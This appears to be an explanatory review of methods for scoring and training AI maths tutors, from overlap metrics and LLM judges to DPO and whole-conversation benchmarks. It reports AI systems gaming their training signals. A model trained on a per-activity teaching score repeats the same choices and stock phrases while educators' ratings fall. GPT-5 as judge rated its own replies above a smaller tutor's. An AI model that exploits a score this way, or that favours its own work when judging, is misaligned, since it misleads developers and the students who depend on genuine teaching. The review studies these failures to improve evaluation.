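Annotators can count how often a tutor reveals the answer in a few hundred replies, but they can't score replies fast enough for a developer who wants to check every new version. Training a tutor requires even more scores, since a single round can involve thousands of candidate replies. Lee and colleagues used a language model to label the thousands of replies in their course logs.

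Researchers mostly use three kinds of automatic scorer: measures of overlap with a reference reply, classifiers trained on human labels, and general-purpose language models used as judges.

### Overlap with a reference reply

BLEU, a measure that comes from machine translation, compares the tutor's wording with the reference reply. It takes the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference (*p*₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words (*p*₂ to *p*₄):

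BLEU = 100 × *BP* × ⁴√(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄).

*BP*, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the reply is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

Suppose the reference reply in the pencil problem is "Not quite. How many pencils are in one box, and how many boxes are there?" The reply "What does your 15 count?" shares no words with the reference and gets a BLEU score of 0. The reply "Not quite. There are 12 pencils in one box and 3 boxes, so the answer is 29" gives away the answer but scores about 19, because it shares 10 of its 17 words, 4 of its 16 word pairs, 2 of its 15 triples and 1 of its 14 four-word runs with the reference.

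BERTScore is more flexible about wording. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings in context get similar lists. The program then matches every word in the reply to the closest word in the reference, and every word in the reference to the closest word in the reply. It averages each set of similarities and combines the two averages into one score. A tutor who writes "container" instead of "box" scores only slightly lower. But "What does your 15 count?" makes a different teaching move from the reference, so it still has few close matches.

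*Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* used both measures on the Italian exercises, including for the four models whose replies people also rated.

| Model | BLEU | BERTScore | Coherence, as people rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval model | 5.9 | 0.690 | Poor |
| BART-base, choosing its own move | 5.6 | 0.707 | Good |
| BART-base with extra signals | 6.0 | 0.702 | Good |
| BART-base, given the human tutor's move | 9.6 | 0.726 | Good |

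Despite its poor coherence, the retrieval model scores slightly higher on BLEU than the BART-base model that chose its own moves. The researchers note that the models that wrote their own replies lost points because those replies were too short. The retrieval model copied whole sentences from human tutors, so it probably avoided most of that penalty. BERTScore does rank the retrieval model last, but only 0.036 below the best of the four models.

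The bigger problem is that CIMA's reference replies are weak, yet a system that copied them word for word would earn a perfect BLEU score of 100. The researchers concluded that such measures can't capture what good tutors do to give students space to reflect and explain.

Maurya and colleagues also object that trivial replies such as "Hello" can inflate the scores, and that in a live lesson there is usually no reference reply to compare with. On *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for maths tutoring with images, BERTScore had a correlation of only 0.230 with experts' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

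### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on enough human-labelled examples can score a tutor's reply without a reference reply. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, report on a competition in which more than 50 teams built such classifiers. The organisers released 2,476 tutor replies with human labels for four of MRBench's eight dimensions: mistake identification, mistake location, guidance and actionability. Each team's system then predicted "yes", "to some extent" or "no" for 1,547 new replies.

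The organisers ranked the systems by macro F1, because accuracy is misleading when one label dominates. Suppose 74 of 100 replies identify the mistake, 9 do so to some extent and 17 don't. A scorer that always answers "yes" would be 74% accurate.

F1 is calculated for each label from two shares. Precision is the share of the scorer's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the replies with that label that it finds. F1 combines them:

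F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For "yes", precision is 0.74 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.85. The scorer never uses the other two labels, so each has an F1 of 0. Macro F1, the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, is 0.28. These label proportions nearly match those in the competition's test data for mistake identification, where always answering "yes" gives an accuracy of 73.6% and a macro F1 of 28.3 out of 100.

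The best systems scored 71.8 for mistake identification, 59.8 for mistake location and 58.3 for guidance, with actionability between the highest and the lowest. These macro F1 scores understate how often the systems were right, because the rare middle label counts for a third of the total. In the 100-reply example, a scorer that labelled every "yes" and "no" correctly but called the nine middle cases "yes" would be right 91% of the time and have a macro F1 of only 65.

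When Kochmar and colleagues also scored the systems with "yes" and "to some extent" merged, the best results rose to 91.9 for identification and 84.0 for location. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the "to some extent" label, which people also find hard to apply consistently.

The top teams used different techniques. The winner for mistake identification relied on carefully worded prompts, while the runner-up fine-tuned two models and added artificial training examples. The winner for mistake location combined prompts for Gemini 2.5 Pro with further training of other models.

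In a fifth track, systems had to identify which of nine tutors had written each reply, and the best scored 97.0. The systems could therefore recognise a tutor's style far more reliably than they could judge its teaching. The same nine tutors wrote the training and test replies, and GPT-4 had identified mistakes far more often than Phi3, so a scorer that had learned to recognise their styles could often guess the label without assessing the maths. Such a scorer would be much less reliable on a tutor absent from its training data, but the competition didn't test this.

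Naeem and colleagues built AITutor-EvalKit partly so that people outside research could use such scorers. On its web page, a teacher can pick a maths problem and see a tutor's reply with its labels, or compare two tutors side by side. The toolkit's own scorer, LoMTL, is a single model with about 2 billion parameters that scores all four dimensions. The researchers used the competition's test data to compare it with GPT-5 and with Prometheus2, an open model trained to evaluate other models.

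| Scorer | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LoMTL | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Prometheus2 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

LoMTL had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same project, while the other two worked from instructions. But it tended to answer "yes" when people had chosen "to some extent" or "no", so it overrates weak tutors.

LoMTL's results for unfamiliar tutors are more worrying. Petukhova and colleagues had LoMTL and GPT-5 score SocraticLM, a model trained to teach through questions. When the researchers read SocraticLM's replies themselves, they found that it often asked general questions unrelated to the student's mistake. On mistake identification, GPT-5 labelled 87% of the replies "no", while LoMTL labelled 88% "to some extent". If "to some extent" counts as half a point, SocraticLM averages 0.09 from GPT-5 and 0.50 from LoMTL. The researchers suspect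 that LoMTL is too small to detect irrelevant questions.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can score replies from a description of what to look for, without any training examples. The first results on tutoring were poor. In 2024, Maurya and colleagues had Prometheus2 and the small model Llama-3.1-8B label MRBench's replies and compared their labels with people's. Except on human-likeness, most of the correlations were negative, so replies that a model scored higher tended to get slightly lower scores from people.

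The researchers called these experiments preliminary because they had tried only one prompt and two small models. They suggested that neither model had been trained on much material about teaching. Later studies support their caution, showing that results depend heavily on the judge, the instructions and how researchers measure agreement.

#### The judge

GPT-5 did much better than Prometheus2 on the competition data, but a stronger model may still favour its own work. Petukhova and colleagues compared GPT-5 with their own small tutor. As judge, GPT-5 ranked itself higher in most cases, while LoMTL and the human annotators more often ranked the small tutor higher. Agreement with the annotators was a kappa of 0.52 for LoMTL and 0.44 for GPT-5, compared with 0.55 among the annotators themselves.

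By that standard, both judges come fairly close to human agreement. But the comparison covers only 105 pairs, most of them judged by one person, so the difference between 0.44 and 0.52 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model, and newer judges may do better.

#### The rubric

More detailed instructions usually help LLM judges. In *MMTutorBench*, a standard LLM judge had a correlation of 0.563 with experts, compared with 0.725 for a judge given a detailed rubric. *RubricRAG* (2026), which covers evaluation in general, found that rubrics written by people for each question helped judges more than coarser ones did. Language models were weak at writing such rubrics without examples to draw on, so people still have to do part of the work.

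The most useful detail to give an automatic judge is where one score ends and the next begins. *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026) studied automatic judges of pretest questions, which check what students know before a lesson. Defining the boundaries between scores improved agreement with people more than asking the judges to reason carefully, and doing both worked best.

*PReMISE* (2026) gives an example of how a rubric without such detail can fail. If the only criteria are that answers be "helpful, factual, and clear", a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days. Similarly, a complete homework solution could pass a tutoring rubric that measures only helpfulness.

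However, instructions do not always make a model's judgments reliable. Petukhova and Kochmar used four kinds of prompt to have GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro choose the better of two tutor replies. The models matched people's choices in 58% to 66% of 337 pairs. A prompt with guidelines worked best, and combining all three models raised the figure only to 67%. The researchers considered this too unreliable for labelling data on a large scale.

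#### The measure of agreement

Suppose teachers give three of a tutor's replies 5, 4 and 3 points, and a judge gives them 4, 3 and 2. The scores correlate perfectly, but the judge's are always one point lower. This judge could help a developer choose the best of the three replies, but a school that used its scores to accept only tutors with an average of at least 4 would wrongly reject this tutor, which averages 4 with the teachers.

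In *ExplainRoute* (2026), three teaching assistants from an introductory Java course rated 200 programming tutor replies with the same rubric as an LLM judge. The assistants and the judge agreed on the ranking of the tutoring methods but differed in how generously they scored. Agreement among the assistants was only fair.

Similar averages can also hide disagreement between judges. Two judges in *MMTutorBench* gave GPT-5 almost identical average totals, 4.41 and 4.40, but one scored it 0.85 for brevity and the other 0.93. Even with identical averages, judges could disagree about individual replies.

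A correlation of 0.725, a kappa of 0.52 and a macro F1 of 0.60 are not directly comparable because they are different measures. Comparing judges requires running them on the same replies and calculating the same measure for each.

### Reward models

For training, a developer usually wants one number per reply instead of several labels. A reward model supplies it. Petukhova and Kochmar trained one with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Tack and Piech used to turn people's choices into scores. Here *p* is the probability, according to that formula, that people prefer the better reply of a pair, and training minimises

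loss = −log *p*.

The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the better reply 2 points higher than the worse one, but 1.31 when it scores the better reply 1 point lower. In the second case, training adjusts the model to reverse the order.

The formula needs many pairs in which one reply is known to be better. The researchers obtained 2,979 from MRBench by taking a weighted sum of its labels, using weights they chose themselves. For the rest, they had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite existing replies to make each better or worse in one respect, such as locating the mistake. Two people checked a sample of these artificial pairs and agreed with the intended order in 97% and 92% of cases.

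The best reward model, a specialised one with only half a billion parameters, matched people's judgements on 74% of 414 pairs. Two much larger general-purpose reward models matched them on 64% and 68%. When the small model was trained only on the MRBench pairs, it matched them on 68%.

The improvement from 68% to 74% is less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The researchers tried adding each group of artificial pairs in turn, with results from 67% to 74% on the same test pairs. The 74% is the best of these results, so it is probably partly due to luck. When the researchers used the two best combinations to train two larger models, neither model exceeded 70%.

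Petukhova and Kochmar also show that an easy test can make a scorer look better than it is. Their new model and an earlier reward model by Macina and colleagues both picked the expert's reply over the novice's in 83% of pairs from Bridge, but the earlier model was right on only 69% of the human preference pairs. Bridge's novices used so many stock phrases that a scorer can tell their replies from the experts' with little ability to judge teaching.

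### Training tutors on preferences

Developers can use scores to train the tutor itself. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of good replies and lowers that of bad ones. For a preferred reply *w* and a rejected reply *l*,

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))]).

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is that probability before this stage, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. At first both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of *w* and halving that of *l* reduces the loss to 0.63. Unlike imitation training, which can only copy a reply, this method also pushes the model away from replies such as "The answer is 29".

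#### Combining a rubric with predicted success

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, tried to reward replies that help the student as well as those that look like good teaching. For each point in a MathDial conversation, they collected replies from the human tutor and three language models, and scored each reply as

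score = λ × *y* + (1 − λ) × *r*.

The first part, *y*, is the chance that the student's next answer will be correct, as estimated by a model called LLMKT. The second, *r*, is GPT-4o's overall rating on a rubric that covers accuracy, progress, identifying the error, hinting, withholding the answer and encouragement. With λ set to 0.5, the two parts count equally. When one reply scored more than 0.1 above another, the two formed a pair, with the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one.

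The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy GPT-4o's replies and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) with 9,662 preference pairs. Two university students later rated some of the resulting replies without knowing which tutor had written them.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct answer | GPT-4o's rating (1 to 10) | Students' rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 | 7.36 |
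| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 | 8.07 |
| Llama after copying GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 | – |
| Llama after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 | 8.55 |

DPO should produce a large rise in predicted success, here from 0.47 to 0.65, because LLMKT provided both the training signal and the measurement. The same applies to GPT-4o's rating. The students' ratings are more independent, and they favour the trained model over both GPT-4o and the human tutors. But they cover only 50 turns from 10 conversations, and the two students hardly agreed. Their rubric ratings correlated at 0.15, and their rankings of which reply would lead to a correct answer correlated at 0.06.

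One of the paper's examples raises a further doubt. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student calculates that a dozen brings in $60 and counts it all as profit. The human tutor replies that the profit isn't $60, because Chloe had to buy the strawberries, and asks the student to try again. The trained model's reply directs the student to the cost of half a dozen with the question "how much is $50 divided by 2?"

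LLMKT estimated the chance of a correct answer at 0.33 after the human's reply and 0.84 after the model's, and GPT-4o rated the two replies 4 and 10. But the human had named the mistake, and the student only needed to subtract $50 from $60. The model's question is easier because it has already chosen the operation for the student, and answering it is a detour. Training a tutor to maximise the chance that the student's next answer is correct rewards questions like this. Scarlatos and colleagues say the model's questions usually require more than simple arithmetic, but acknowledge that the model sometimes ignores progress the student has already made.

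They included the rubric partly to prevent oversimplified questions, and they tested how much weight it needs. As λ rose from 0 to 1, predicted success generally increased and the rubric rating generally fell. Dropping the rubric altogether, by raising λ from 0.75 to 1, did not increase predicted success any further.

GPT-3.5 played the students in MathDial, so even an accurate prediction from LLMKT describes how a language model would answer, not how a real student would. The researchers call this their most significant limitation.

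#### When two scorers disagree about the gains

Petukhova and colleagues generated 29,390 preference pairs instead of scoring existing replies. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to each incorrect solution, and GPT-4.1 then rewrote it with one flaw, such as a factual error or revealing the answer. They trained models in two stages, first by imitation and then with DPO, and gave them the correct solution to each problem.

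Training greatly improved factual accuracy. Before it, only 13.7% of replies from the open model Qwen3-8B were free of factual errors, as judged by GPT-5. Imitation raised this to 59.7%. DPO at first added almost nothing, and the researchers noticed that the model kept copying wrong numbers from the problem or the student's work. They added 20,000 pairs in which the worse reply differed only in its numbers, and the share rose to 70.1%. About three replies in ten still contained a factual error, so the tutor is far from ready for students.

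To see whether the teaching also improved, they had GPT-5 and LoMTL score the factually correct replies. The table shows the percentage that received a "yes".

| Model and stage | Scorer | Mistake identified | Guidance | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | GPT-5 | 43 | 62 | 58 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | GPT-5 | 57 | 74 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | LoMTL | 69 | 61 | 82 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | LoMTL | 82 | 75 | 92 |
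| GPT-4.1-nano, imitation | GPT-5 | 47 | 73 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, DPO | GPT-5 | 35 | 46 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, imitation | LoMTL | 84 | 81 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, DPO | LoMTL | 85 | 86 | 97 |

Both scorers rated Qwen3-8B higher after DPO, which makes the gain more believable than either result alone. For GPT-4.1-nano, the conclusion depends on the scorer. LoMTL rated the DPO version the best of all the models tested, so a team using only LoMTL would have released it. GPT-5 rated it clearly worse than the version without DPO, with half the share of actionable replies and more factual errors.

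People's judgments support the first stage of training, imitation, more clearly than the second, DPO. People preferred Qwen3-8B after imitation to the original in 67.6% of comparisons, but preferred the DPO version to the imitation version in only 35.3%. They could also call two replies equally good or equally poor, so the second figure doesn't mean they thought DPO made the tutor worse.

### Higher scores and worse teaching

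In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) deliberately trained a model to maximise a teaching score, then asked educators what they thought of the result. The model wrote lesson plans instead of holding conversations, but the score had the same form as many tutoring rubrics. Each plan had five activities, and for each one the model made five choices, such as how much support to give, and explained them. The score compared every choice with a description of the learner and averaged the results on a scale from −1 to 1.

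The researchers had a trained version of the open model Qwen3-32B write new plans for the 30 learners whose plans from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored worst. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But when 31 people with education degrees rated the plans without knowing what had changed, their average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

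The reason lies in the arithmetic. If *s*(*a*) is the score of activity *a* for a given learner, a plan's score is

(*s*(*a*₁) + *s*(*a*₂) + *s*(*a*₃) + *s*(*a*₄) + *s*(*a*₅)) / 5.

The description of the learner stays the same throughout the plan, so the formula scores the fifth activity as if the first four had taught nothing. The highest possible score therefore goes to a plan that repeats the activity with the highest *s* five times. The trained model made the same five choices for every activity in every plan, including plans for 200 learners who were not in its training data. Scoring tutor replies one at a time has the same weakness. "What does your 15 count?" could earn full marks five times in a row, though a student who couldn't answer it the first time needs a different reply.

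The model also stopped adapting the type of thinking task to the learner and gave all 200 new learners iterative practice. Its score for choosing the task type fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four choices hid this drop in the average score.

The experiment shows that maximizing this kind of score leads to repetition, but not how quickly ordinary training would produce it. The researchers trained the model on plans that already had the highest possible score, so every training example contained the repetition. A method that rewards gradual improvement might stop before reaching that point. In a second version, they corrected only one type of choice per example and left the rest varied. This avoided the collapse but raised the score at most about a third as much.

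Repetition may not be the only reason ratings fell. The trained model copied nearly all its explanations from a bank of 100 stock phrases that didn't mention the learner, and educators may have disliked those too. Still, about a fifth to a quarter of their comments on the weakest aspect of these plans mentioned repetition. Plans with such comments received an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 for the rest.

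Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a score can be valid for measuring teaching and still be unsafe to train on. Their own score is an imperfect test of this conclusion because it had no clear relation to the educators' ratings even before training. Those early ratings were almost all 4 or 5, so there was little variation for any score to match.

The researchers tried to fix this by recalculating the scores so that the learner could progress during the plan. Repetition was then usually no longer the best strategy, and the trained model's lead shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. But the original plans still didn't score higher, although the educators had rated them much higher.

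The researchers recommend that anyone who publishes a score also publish an example of a response that would earn full marks. If a rubric rewards only withholding the answer, "Good try!" could earn full marks. Ai2, a research institute, similarly criticises existing benchmarks because most reward one behaviour, such as never giving away the answer or always offering a hint. The researchers also advise keeping some measures out of the score. In the researchers' experiment, a simple count of repeated choices revealed the problem at once. Training did not push the model to improve that count because it was not part of the training target.

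## Whole conversations: when to help and when to hold back

An annotator who reads only a tutor's latest reply can't tell that the tutor is asking a stuck student the same good question for the fifth time. It is also hard to tell from a single reply that a tutor is helping too much, because it can offer a sensible hint at every turn to a student who needed none.

*DICE* (2026), a paper on when a tutor should step in, describes a tutor that asked three more guiding questions before confirming a correct answer. In another example, the tutor replied "That's correct!" to a wrong answer. The paper traces such behaviour to training data written with access to the correct solution. A tutor in use often doesn't have the solution and must work out whether the student has finished.

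### Success and telling

Macina and colleagues built an early test of whole conversations for MathDial. Each tutor taught a student played by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, which started from a wrong solution to a maths problem. The researchers then calculated two percentages for the first *k* turns:

- Success@*k* is the share of conversations in which the student reaches the correct final answer at least once.
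- Telling@*k* is the share in which the tutor states the final answer before the student has reached it.

If the student in the pencil problem writes 29 at turn 4, after two hints, the conversation counts towards Success@5 but not Telling@5. If the tutor instead says "The answer is 29" at turn 3 and the student repeats it at turn 4, the conversation counts towards both, because Success@*k* only requires the student to give the right number.

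| Tutor | Success@5 | Telling@5 | Success@10 | Telling@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that only asks "What is the next step?" | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 29% | 16% | 53% | 32% |
| Flan-T5, 780 million parameters, trained on MathDial | 30% | under 1% | 39% | 4% |
| Human teachers, in the recorded conversations | 59% | under 1% | 82% | 4% |

The script repeats the same question. A quarter of its students had reached the answer by turn 5, and that share was no higher by turn 10.

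Neither number is enough on its own to judge a tutor. The script is the best tutor in the table by Telling@*k*, although three out of four of its students never reached the right answer. A tutor that announced the answer at the start of every conversation would probably score close to perfect on Success@*k*.

Even together, the two numbers don't show what share of students reached the answer without being told it first. ChatGPT's successes could include all of the conversations in which it told the answer, or none of them, so its share could be anywhere from 21% to 53%. For Flan-T5 the range is 35% to 39%, so either model could have led more students to work out the answer. Researchers could settle this by also reporting the share of conversations in which the student succeeded without being told the answer.

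Telling@*k* also counts only the final answer, so a tutor can reveal the whole method without raising its Telling@*k* rate. This may be why the human teachers' rate is only 4%, even though they said they had revealed most of the answer in about 14% of conversations.

Those teachers told students more as a conversation went on, often because the student was stuck on one step. An evaluator who counted all telling as an error would penalise experienced teachers for a deliberate choice.

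Success is hard to measure. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) scored the same 2,250 maths tutoring dialogues in three ways: by a strict match with the expected answer, by extracting the number from the student's reply, and with an LLM judge calibrated against people. Measured success ranged from 42.1% to 81.3% depending on the method. This gap is wider than the one between ChatGPT and the script in MathDial, so success rates from two studies are comparable only if both judged answers in the same way.

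### Replaying moments that teachers picked

Success and telling describe a conversation's outcome, but a tutor can reach a good outcome while helping far more than the student needed. *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues) presents TutorMoments, a benchmark that tests whether a tutor gives the kind of help a student needs at a particular moment.

The researchers started with transcripts of 462 real online sessions, nearly all in maths, between 198 students in grades 2 to 7 and 173 human tutors, who were trained volunteers or college students. They recruited 27 teachers, all with more than three years' experience teaching maths, to read 122 of the transcripts. The teachers marked moments when the tutor tried, or should have tried, to make a problem more accessible (scaffolding) or to demand more thinking (a "push for rigor"). A tutor can push for rigor by asking a student to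 explain a correct answer or to try the next problem without help.

On average, 3.5 teachers described each moment in their own words. A majority considered scaffolding appropriate in 738 moments and a push for rigor in 260. The test uses 260 moments of each kind.

The researchers also looked for over-scaffolding, help that removes more of the thinking from a task than the situation requires. In one session, a student starting a new problem said they could do it without help, but the tutor led them through every step with guiding questions. Many rubrics would credit such questions as scaffolding. The teacher who read the transcript called it over-scaffolding because it kept the student from making sense of the problem and the tutor from seeing what the student understood.

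In the test, an AI tutor receives the real transcript up to the chosen moment and takes over. It writes three turns, with two simulated student turns in between. Claude Opus 4.8 then describes what the tutor did, in the style of the teachers' notes, and further prompts convert the description into labels. To pass, the tutor must scaffold at a scaffolding moment or push for rigor at a rigor moment, without over-scaffolding in either case.

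Each model was tested with two prompts. The plain prompt told it to use everything it knew about great tutoring, and the informed prompt explained when to scaffold, when to push for rigor and what over-scaffolding is. The table shows the percentage of moments each tutor passed and, under "restraint", the percentage of all 520 moments in which it avoided over-scaffolding.

| Tutor | Plain: scaffolding | Plain: rigor | Plain: restraint | Informed: scaffolding | Informed: rigor | Informed: restraint |
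|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 21 | 46 | 86 | 83 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57 | 8 | 44 | 83 | 79 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 9 | 38 | 71 | 49 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 22 | 55 | 90 | 71 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 16 | 60 | 88 | 65 | 82 |
| GPT 5.5 | 27 | 5 | 17 | 77 | 53 | 67 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18 | 2 | 19 | 74 | 40 | 60 |
| Human tutors (no prompt) | 46 | 18 | 50 | – | – | – |

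With the plain prompt, every model passed fewer than a quarter of the rigor moments, and GPT 5.5 over-scaffolded in 83% of all moments. The human tutors did no better than many of the models, but their scores come from a selection of their weaker moments, because the researchers had asked the teachers to flag ineffective tutoring.

The informed prompt helped every model. Since it describes the behaviour that the score rewards, some of the gain comes simply from following instructions. A tutor could also pass both kinds of moment without any judgment about the student, by always giving one hint and asking for one explanation within its three turns. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues compared the mix of actions a tutor used in the two situations. With *S*(*a*) as the share of action *a* in scaffolding moments and *R*(*a*) as its share in rigor moments, they calculated

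*D* = Σ *S*(*a*) × log(*S*(*a*) / *R*(*a*)),

which is 0 when the two mixes are identical. The human tutors had a value of 0.18. The informed prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.14 to 0.31, so it did distinguish more between the two situations. Claude Opus 4.8 only rose from 0.17 to 0.18, although it passed four times as many rigor moments as before. It may have demanded more thinking from all students instead of recognising which ones were ready.

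The automatic scorer detected only 55% of the pushes for rigor that teachers had described in human tutoring, so the rigor scores may be too low. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored its own replies, so the ranking of the best models is less certain than the effect of the prompt, which appeared in all seven models. The teachers often differed too. When more than one commented, they were unanimous on whether scaffolding was appropriate in 68% of cases, and on rigor in 63%.

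### Default help and how students respond

Many students use a general assistant with no tutoring prompt. Lee and colleagues analysed logs from a university course where students did this, and rated each reply from 0 (no real help) to 4 (a complete solution). The average was 3.43, and the kind of request made little difference. Replies to requests to write something averaged 3.72, and replies to conceptual questions, which a student might ask to understand the material, still averaged 3.38.

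The student's next turn was a conceptual question 40.5% of the time after an explanation and 26.0% of the time after a complete solution. After a solution, the most common next turn was another request to write something. The pattern held within broad types of request, but students who mainly wanted finished code may have both received more solutions and asked for more.

Adding the average level of help barely improved predictions of exam scores that already used students' earlier results and what they had asked. This is only weak evidence that the level of help doesn't matter, because there were hardly any hints to compare with the explanations and solutions.

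A tutor that gives hints also depends on the student to respond to them. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined this in more than 9,000 chats from nine datasets. GPT-5-mini scored how much the tutor scaffolded, from 1 to 5, and the student's "uptake", from −1 for overriding the tutor's lead to 1 for following it. The table gives the range of dataset averages.

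| Type of dataset | Number | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for tutoring, including MathDial | 4 | 3.02 to 3.97 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Chatbots in real use, instructed to scaffold | 3 | 2.43 to 4.05 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Chatbots in real use, without such instructions | 2 | 1.41 to 1.67 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The 0.68 comes from a published sample of Khan Academy chats that the researchers describe as filtered examples of effective use. The other two chatbots with instructions to scaffold averaged 0.30 and 0.36. Developers who test on benchmark dialogues therefore see much more cooperative students than those who will use their product.

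Simulated students are only part of the reason. One of the benchmarks consists of conversations between real school students and human tutors, and its average uptake of 0.76 is almost the same as MathDial's 0.75. Neagu and colleagues suggest that a student can ignore a chatbot's question without seeming rude. Age may also matter, because the benchmarks cover school students, while four of the five chatbots in real use served university students.

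Low uptake isn't necessarily bad. In one example, a chatbot asks whether the student remembers how to compute part of a gradient, and the student asks for the general formula. This turn scores −0.5 for uptake, even though the student has asked for the knowledge they lack. The researchers argue that students often bypass scaffolding because it doesn't fit their goal, such as when they have been stuck for hours and need a direct answer. They didn't measure learning, so they can't tell how often a student who bypasses a hint is right to do so.

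### Is revealing the answer a fault?

Revealing the answer counts as a fault in MRBench and many other benchmarks. Pisan (2026) defends this position in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* with a randomised study. In the study, an unrestricted chatbot raised students' practice scores but lowered their scores on a later test taken without the chatbot. A version that guided students with questions kept the practice gain and removed the loss on the later test.

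Pisan adds that a prompt alone does not reliably stop a capable model from giving in to a frustrated student. Pisan's own tutor therefore runs inside software that limits each turn to one of eight levels of help and removes solution code. Such a rule is also easy to check. Anyone can see whether a reply contains "29", while experienced teachers often disagree about when to help.

Some evidence suggests that human tutors also hold back throughout a conversation. *Representation Learning to Study Temporal Dynamics in Tutorial Scaffolding* compared the wording of 1,576 real maths dialogues with the text of the correct solutions. The tutors' messages differed greatly from the solutions from beginning to end. But messages averaged only 29 characters, and a short message such as "it's 29" can reveal the answer without closely resembling a worked solution.

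The other side holds that the right amount of help depends on the student and the moment. Research on "productive failure" supports part of each position. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that students can understand a concept more deeply if they struggle with a problem before being taught how to solve it. The benefit depends on how well the teacher supports the struggle. Related studies of human tutoring found that explanations work best after a student has got stuck, which is a good reason to delay an explanation as long as the tutor eventually gives one.

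If help never comes, the student may end up "wheel-spinning", or practising a skill repeatedly without mastering it. Ahtisham and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1,260 sessions of a university chemistry course. The GPT-4o tutor had instructions never to solve the problem and to give more specific hints after each wrong answer. The researchers counted a student as stuck after an error, a hesitant answer or a request for help, and as recovered if the next turn was completely correct.

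Students recovered in 39.7% of cases on the first stuck turn, 26.2% on the third and 18.8% from the sixth onwards. The tutor's prompt included four questions to ask in order. Asking one of these worked well at first, and students recovered in 55.5% of cases. When it failed, they recovered in 28.1% of cases if the tutor asked a scripted question again and 39.8% if it addressed their error instead. The tutor made that switch in only 88 cases, so the difference of 12 percentage points has a 95% range of roughly 0 to 23, which would probably be wider if it accounted for several cases coming from the same session.

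A statistical model of all the stuck turns gives stronger support. Asking a scripted question was associated with a recovery rate 20 points higher on the first stuck turn but only 3 points higher on the fourth, while the advantage for addressing the error grew from 5 points to 12. Giving a direct answer was associated with slightly lower recovery at every stage, so these sessions support telling the student what is wrong but not giving the solution.

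Being stuck may also drive students away. In a fifth of the sessions, the student left within ten turns without reaching the calculation. The tutor had mostly kept asking these students which concepts were relevant, and they could not say.

These are only associations, because nobody assigned the tutor's replies at random and students who stay stuck for four turns differ from those who recover after one. A correct next turn is also a poor measure of learning, because a student may recover by copying.

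The researchers also tested a simple ban on answers with a newer model, GPT 5.6, giving it the context of 150 of these stuck turns. When told only to act as a tutor, it gave a direct answer in 50.7% of its replies. When told to guide the student instead of giving the answer, it asked a question every time and never gave even a partial hint. For example, one student thought that the average mass of a mixture of two isotopes was greater than the mass of either. Under the ban, the model told the student to test the idea and asked how to write the fraction of each isotope. The course's own tutor explained that the average must lie between the two masses, then asked how to use that fact.

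The two sides mostly agree on how to respond to a student's first mistake, since few people on either side would start with "The answer is 29". They disagree about how to help a student who is still stuck after several questions. In that case, the results of the chemistry sessions support giving more specific help.

### What simulated students get wrong

Researchers often test whole conversations with a simulated student, because real students are slow and expensive to recruit. Teachers in MathDial rated most of the simulated student's behaviour as typical of a sixth grader, but comparisons with transcripts of real students make simulated students look less realistic.

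In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models write the student's next turn in real maths dialogues between middle school students and human tutors, then compared each turn with what the real student wrote. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with an ordinary prompt made the same error only 2% to 3% of the time. Prompted models also gave too many correct answers and wrote too much. One wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." where the student had written "yes".

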